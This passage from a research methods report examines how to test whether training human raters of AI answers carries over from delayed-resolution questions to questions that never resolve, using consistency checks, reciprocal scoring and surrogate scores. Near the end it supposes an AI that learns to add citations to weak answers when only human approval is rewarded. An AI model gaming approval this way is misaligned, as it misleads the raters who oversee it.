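A developer can estimate how much these differences matter by sorting a sample of its raters' real work into the five groups. Suppose it sets aside the questions about value and finds that delayed questions represent 40% of the rest well. If training improves the Brier score by 0.03 on that 40%, it contributes 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 to the average gain over all the remaining questions. An average harm of only 0.02 on the other 60% would cancel this, since 0.6 × 0.02 is also 0.012. The work people most want AI to do probably involves more hidden causes than lost accounts,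 so the untested part may well be the larger one.

### Short-run accuracy and views about the far future

Delayed questions would be a better guide to questions that never resolve if people who are accurate about the near future were also accurate about the distant future. Researchers designed the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to look for this link. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

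Participants' accuracy on these 38 questions did not correlate significantly with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero.

The result leaves open whether short-run skill is useful for long-run questions. The institute compared people's short-run accuracy with their long-run views, because nobody knows yet whose long-run views are accurate. Suppose the right probability for some catastrophe is 5%. The best short-run forecasters all say between 4% and 6%, while the worst say anything from 1% to 9%. Skill has carried over, but both groups average 5%, so the correlation is zero. The correlation would also be zero if skill had not carried over and both groups' views were scattered equally widely.

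Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that delayed questions can stand in for questions that never resolve. Participants who expected rapid progress in AI might have scored well on the AI questions and also thought AI very dangerous. Their accuracy about the speed of progress wouldn't mean they were right about the danger.

The short-run scores were also a rough measure of skill. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and so little variation makes a correlation hard to detect. Which group did better depended on the subject. On four measures of AI progress, experts gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. On green hydrogen, the superforecasters were closer. Their median forecast for its cost in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the true figure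 was $7.50.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change therefore helps forecasters over three years, but it could make their forecasts much less accurate over a century.

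People may also reason differently when they won't be proved wrong for decades. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the tournament's journal paper, that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views once the risk of an embarrassing result is remote. That may be right, but people who sincerely believed the danger would come from much more advanced AI would have made the same forecasts.

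The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Researchers can then compare accuracy over about three years with accuracy over about eight, a more direct test than comparing accuracy with opinions.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

Tetlock and colleagues have already made a comparison of this kind over a longer period. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters (13 people, then 34) which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also forecast changes to national borders. Some forecasters specialised in these subjects, and the others were well-educated generalists. All the answers were known by 2022.

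| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell on both subjects as the period grew longer, but error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Specialists had an advantage on nuclear weapons at both five and 25 years, but had none on borders even at five years.

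For a test of training, the lasting gap between specialists and others matters more than the overall decline, because it suggests that an advantage measured over a short period can last over a much longer one. Where specialists had no short-range advantage, none appeared later, so a course that shows no benefit on near-term questions probably shouldn't be assumed to help on distant ones.

This evidence is limited because two subjects can't establish a general rule. Border changes were also about twice as common as new nuclear powers over 25 years, which may explain part of the faster decline. The nuclear results depend on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters some chance of success, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. The specialists also had years of relevant knowledge, which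 may last better than habits from a short course.

The same forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation put it at 5% over ten years, and the others at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened by 2007, they would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Even 25 years without a nuclear war is weak evidence about the true risk, because if the chance of war were 5% every year, there would still be a 0.95²⁵ = 28% chance of avoiding one for that long.

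Distant questions also require a skill that near ones hardly use, which is working out how risk accumulates. If an event has a 1% chance each year and the years are independent, its chance over a century is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

Tetlock and colleagues found that when people gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years, their forecasts for longer periods usually rose too little. A course could teach people to calculate how much a forecast should rise as the period gets longer. Questions with an answer key could test that calculation, but a question about next quarter's profit can't.

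### What a report may claim

Delayed questions are usually more precise and closer in time than questions that never resolve, so they are mostly easier. If a course fails on delayed questions, that should lower confidence that it helps with never-resolving ones more than success would raise it. A course on finding errors is an exception, since it could fail on questions about company profits and still help people check proofs.

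Whatever the result, the report should

- give the trained group's advantage on delayed questions, with its 95% interval, and show calibration and discrimination separately
- say which subjects, periods and AI systems the questions covered
- say which of the five kinds of never-resolving question the raters will face, and roughly how often
- list the differences between the delayed and never-resolving questions that the researchers tested, and those that they only assumed away.

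The table shows what the researchers may then conclude.

| Result on delayed questions | They may claim | They may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: the whole interval is above zero | The training helped on questions like these when nobody could check the answer. It probably also helps with closely matched lost facts, and with counterfactuals if the test used randomised trials. | The training helps with never-resolving questions in general, or makes raters better judges of values, hidden causes or the distant future. |
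| Null: the interval includes zero | If the interval also excludes any useful benefit, the training probably has little value for questions like these. If it doesn't, the test was too small to tell. | The training doesn't transfer, or is useless for finding errors in arguments. |
| Negative: the whole interval is below zero | The training did harm on these questions with this AI system. Developers shouldn't rely on it for similar never-resolving questions until they know why. | The training made people worse at judging arguments, unless discrimination also fell. They may only have become too distrustful of an AI that was usually right. |

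## Adding checks that work without any answer

Researchers can assess some features of judgements without knowing the right answer, such as whether a rater's probabilities are consistent with one another or how closely raters agree. Neither is the same as accuracy, but both can be measured on delayed and never-resolving questions. Once the delayed answers arrive, researchers can see which of these measures identified the accurate raters and use those measures on the questions that never resolve. This requires its own version of the stand-in assumption, since a measure that tracks accuracy on delayed questions may not track it on never-resolving ones.

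### Probabilities that don't fit together

Suppose a rater reads an AI answer claiming that Oakline's profit rose by more than 4% and gives it a 70% chance of being right. An hour later the same rater reads an answer claiming that it didn't, and gives that one 45%. Exactly one of the answers is right, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, not 115%. If the rater paid 70p for a bet that returns £1 if the first answer is right, and 45p for the same bet on the second, the rater would spend £1.15 and get back £1 whatever Oakline reported.

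Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (a separate paper from the one on pitfalls), turned this idea into a score. It is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities in a market with certain standard rules. If p is the probability of a claim and r is the probability of its opposite, then

inconsistency = −2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)).

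For 70% and 45%, the formula gives −2 ln(0.620 + 0.367) = 0.024. Probabilities that add up to 100% score 0. The researchers counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the score for 50% and 60%. That pair misses 100% by ten points, and the same gap scores higher near certainty, with 89% and 1% scoring 0.057.

They used ten checks. One is that a claim can't be more probable than something it implies, so a rise of more than 8% can't be likelier than a rise of more than 4%. Another concerns conditional probabilities. The chance that Oakline and its main rival both report higher profits should equal the chance that the rival does, multiplied by the chance that Oakline does if the rival does. These checks work just as well on a question that never resolves, such as how many more sofas a chain would have sold with free delivery.

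Paleka and colleagues tested language models, not people. They compared the inconsistency of about a dozen AI forecasters, built on models from 2024, with their Brier scores. A positive correlation in the table means the less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
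| A claim and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second way of measuring inconsistency gave higher correlations for the ten checks combined, 0.85 and 0.66. The check on opposites would be the easiest to give to raters, but on the news questions its correlation was in the wrong direction. Some of the overall correlation arises because better models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency predicted those scores somewhat better than the exam did.

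In the same paper, researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove particular kinds of contradiction. This made the forecasts more consistent on checks for those contradictions, but it didn't reliably make them more accurate or improve their consistency on other checks. A course that taught raters to make the probabilities of opposite outcomes add up to 100% could easily have the same effect, so it shouldn't teach the checks that researchers plan to use to test the raters.

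Raters who remember saying 70% will say 30% when they see the opposite claim, so related items should be far apart in the session. These items should also form a separate set, because raters in the main test see only one argument per question. The paired arguments allow another check without showing any rater both sides. If profits rose by more than 4% at half of the chains, well-calibrated raters would give that outcome an average probability of 50%, whichever argument they had read. Averages of 70% after one argument and 35% after the other can't both be calibrated.

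Raters can also become more consistent just by becoming more cautious. Suppose untrained raters believe whatever they read and give 80% to each of two opposite answers, while trained raters give 60% to each. Inconsistency falls from 0.45 to 0.04, but neither group can tell which answer is better.

Quality marks can be checked more crudely, by looking for preferences that contradict each other. A rater who prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A has made at least one mistake or is applying a standard that keeps changing.

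### Predicting another panel's forecasts

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that can't be resolved. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the median of the other group. Someone who expects the other group to try hard to find the truth does best by doing the same.

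This reasoning can fail. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same number, only the third outcome is stable. The method therefore depends on having some conscientious people on the panel and on everyone knowing they are there.

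People might also suppress something they know if they think the other group doesn't know it. The suggested remedy is to use large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In the previous section's experiment, people rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters were typically 0.18 standard deviations more accurate than those who expected no score, compared with 0.19 for people rewarded for matching the outcomes. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates instead of only the middle one, the gains were 0.19 and 0.29, a statistically significant difference.

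In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. Nobody could check most of these estimates, because the government never adopted the policies in that form. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Some of that agreement was easy to reach, since two of the policies were bundles that each combined three others on the list. Both teams could also read the same epidemiological models and news.

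The same forecasters predicted total deaths, which did become known. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. These errors don't show that their ranking of policies was wrong, because total deaths differ from the effects of policies. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low rank of contact tracing, but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

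For a test of raters, the reference panel could consist of people who scored well on earlier delayed questions and haven't taken the course. The researchers would compare both groups with the panel's median. They shouldn't pay raters for being close to that median during the main session, because some would then report what they expect the panel to think. When Karger and colleagues surveyed their second set of forecasters afterwards, 7 of the 19 who replied admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though usually not very different from it.

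Reciprocal scoring, which pays raters a bonus for matching a good panel, may be more useful after the test. It is one of the few ways developers can keep raters careful on questions that never resolve.

### Correcting for an unreliable answer

If researchers don't have the correct answer, they may still have a noisy substitute, such as another rater's verdict on the same AI answer. Scoring people directly against that verdict would be unfair, because the other rater is sometimes wrong. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) adjusts the score for the known rate of mistakes.

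Let S₁ be the Brier score a rater would get if the AI's answer were right, and S₀ the score if it were wrong. Let e₁ be the chance that the other rater rejects a right answer, and e₀ the chance that the other rater accepts a wrong one. The surrogate score is

- if the other rater accepts the answer: ((1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀) / (1 − e₁ − e₀)
- if the other rater rejects it: ((1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁) / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

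Suppose that e₁ is 20%, e₀ is 30%, and a rater gives the AI's answer an 80% chance of being right. Then S₁ = 0.04 and S₀ = 0.64, and the surrogate scores are

- accepted: (0.7 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64) / 0.5 = −0.2
- rejected: (0.8 × 0.64 − 0.3 × 0.04) / 0.5 = 1.0.

Neither number looks like a sensible Brier score, but on average they give the rater the same score as someone who knew the answer would. If the AI's answer is right, the other rater accepts it 80% of the time, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.04. If it is wrong, the other rater accepts it 30% of the time, so the average is 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.64.

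Using such verdicts adds noise. Detecting an advantage of 0.04 took 165 questions in the earlier example, but would take about 710 with one verdict per question. Averaging several raters' verdicts would reduce that number if their mistakes were unrelated.

The researchers also need the error rates, and Liu and Chen show how to estimate them from agreement between raters alone. Suppose 70% of the AI's answers are right and all the raters have the error rates above. One rater drawn at random will accept 65% of the answers, two will both accept 47.5%, and three will all accept 36.7%. Only one pair of error rates fits all three figures, provided the researchers know whether more or less than half of the answers are right. They don't need the exact share, but without knowing which side of half it falls on, they couldn't tell good raters from raters who always report the opposite of what they see.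 The formulas also fail if exactly half of the answers are right, so the researchers couldn't apply them unchanged to paired arguments.

This approach is a form of peer prediction, which scores people by comparing their reports with other people's. Liu and Chen's scores ranked people's judgements much as true scores did on seven datasets, and closely approximated the average Brier scores in a forecasting competition. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used such scores in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* to decide whose forecasts to trust when nobody had a track record. Across 14 sets of human forecasts, giving more weight to people with good peer scores made the combined forecasts more accurate.

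But the mathematics depends on raters making their mistakes independently, given the true answer. Raters of AI output all read the same argument, and a persuasive wrong argument will mislead many of them at once. Questions about trivia and world events don't usually come with such an argument, so the results above may be too encouraging for rating AI output.

### Scoring against the crowd while waiting

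ForecastBench faced a more ordinary version of the problem, since many of its questions took months or years to resolve. The benchmark originally scored a forecast on an unresolved market question by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Once the question resolved, the true Brier score replaced this provisional one.

If the crowd is right about the chances, the provisional score measures the forecaster's error without any of the luck in the outcome. A forecast of 70% against a crowd at 60% gets a provisional score of 0.1² = 0.01, but its expected final score is 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25 because luck adds 0.24. Researchers therefore can't average provisional and final scores together unless everyone has answered the same questions, since people with more unresolved questions would look better.

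The disadvantage appears when someone knows more than the crowd. Suppose an event has a true chance of 80% and the crowd says 60%. A forecaster who says 80% has a provisional score of 0.04, and one who copies the crowd scores 0. Their expected final scores are 0.16 and 0.20, so the order reverses once the answers arrive. AI models do copy crowd forecasts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it was shown, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

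ForecastBench now appears to rank forecasters on market questions using resolved answers only. According to Dominus, who examined the code and data in August 2026, its main leaderboard takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the market's, which is calculated from the price on the day forecasts were due. On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173 in the superforecasters' favour. The benchmark then adds back the average difficulty of its questions. Since March 2026, it has also converted the result into an index. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula as 100 × (1 − √score), so always answering 50% on questions of average difficulty earns about 50. New models appear on the leaderboard only after 50 days, because Bastani and colleagues found that a reliable estimate takes about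 that long.

The crowd's forecasts are still used, but as a benchmark to beat instead of a substitute for the answer. That seems the better use in a test of raters too. Researchers could hire a panel to update its forecasts for the open Oakline questions every month, and get an early idea of the result by June 2027. They should label that result provisional and not stop the study because of it. If a question never resolves, there is no approaching answer to move the crowd towards the truth, so the provisional score would only ever measure agreement with the crowd.

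### When everyone learns the same mistake

Agreement rises whenever a course gives raters a common habit, good or bad. Suppose untrained raters judge an AI answer correctly 65% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. Two of them will agree on 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the answers. The course then teaches raters to accept answers that cite company documents and reject the rest. If they follow this rule 90% of the time, two trained raters will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the answers.

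If the rule is right on a share h of the answers, a trained rater is right on 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) of them. The table compares this accuracy with what researchers would infer from the raters' agreement if they assumed that raters' mistakes were unrelated.

| Raters and questions | Two raters agree | Accuracy inferred from agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.5% | 65% | 65% |
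| Trained, rule right on 65% | 82% | 90% | 62% |
| Trained, rule right on 80% | 82% | 90% | 74% |
| Trained, rule right on 50% | 82% | 90% | 50% |

If the rule is right on 65% of the delayed questions, the course lowered accuracy by three points, even though the agreement suggests that it raised accuracy by 25. With outcomes for 165 independent questions and many raters, the 95% interval for the true change would run from about −9 to 3 points, which rules out a gain of 25. The researchers would then know not to trust agreement on the questions that never resolve.

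Now suppose the rule is right on 80% of the delayed questions but only 50% of the never-resolving ones. This could happen if developers trained the AI on outcomes where they existed and on human approval elsewhere, and it learned to add citations to weak answers when only approval counted. On the delayed questions, agreement and accuracy would both rise, so the measure would seem to have passed its test. On the never-resolving questions, agreement would be just as high, but the trained raters would be right only half the time. If the untrained raters were still right 65% of the time, the course would have lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and nothing in the ratings would reveal it.

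Comparing both groups with an outside panel gives some protection. If the rule is right on 65% of the answers, a panel that is as accurate as the untrained raters but makes unrelated mistakes would agree with the untrained raters 54.5% of the time and with the trained raters 53.6% of the time, so the false improvement disappears. But if the panel also trusts answers with citations, it will favour the trained group for the wrong reason. Using an AI system as the panel could be worse, especially if its developer trained it on ratings from the same people.

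Consistency checks don't depend on agreement between raters, so they can catch some shared habits. For example, raters who accept anything with citations will accept two opposite answers if both have citations. The checks would miss a shared belief that is wrong but coherent, such as that every retailer's profits are falling.

### Testing the measures on delayed questions

The researchers should test whether raters who do well on a measure also have better Brier scores on the delayed questions. They should do this separately within each group, and look at discrimination too, so that they don't favor a measure just because it detects caution. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that training raters to do better on the measure makes them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation between consistency and accuracy across forecasters, but making a forecaster more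 consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Similarly, the most consistent raters might be the most accurate before the course, and the course might still raise consistency without improving accuracy.

So the researchers also need to know whether accuracy improves when the measure does. One course and one set of questions give only one comparison, in which the two could improve together by luck. The sets described earlier, which differ in subject, format and waiting time, give several. If training improves consistency about equally in every set but improves accuracy only on the questions about retailers, consistency is a poor guide to where the training works. The set most like the questions that never resolve deserves the most attention.

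If the researchers test enough measures, some will seem to work by chance. Paleka and colleagues reported 40 correlations for individual checks, ranging from −0.36 to 0.92. The researchers should name one or two measures in their registered plan, or choose them using half of the delayed questions and test them on the other half, keeping related questions in the same half. A combined consistency score seems the best first choice, followed by closeness to an outside panel. Of the assumptions behind these measures, the one behind surrogate scores is the most likely to fail when AI answers are persuasive.

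Even a measure that passes supports only a modest claim about the questions that never resolve. For example, the researchers might write that trained raters were more consistent on these questions than the control group, and that gains in consistency had come with gains in accuracy on similar questions whose answers arrived later. They shouldn't convert the difference in consistency into an estimated Brier score.

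Interpreting a bad result takes fewer assumptions than interpreting a good one. If a rater gives 70% to a claim and 45% to its opposite, at least one of those probabilities is wrong by at least 7.5 points, even if nobody ever learns the answer. If trained raters contradict themselves much more often on questions that never resolve than on delayed ones, the developer has a reason to distrust their ratings on the unresolved questions, even if the same raters predicted Oakline's profits well.
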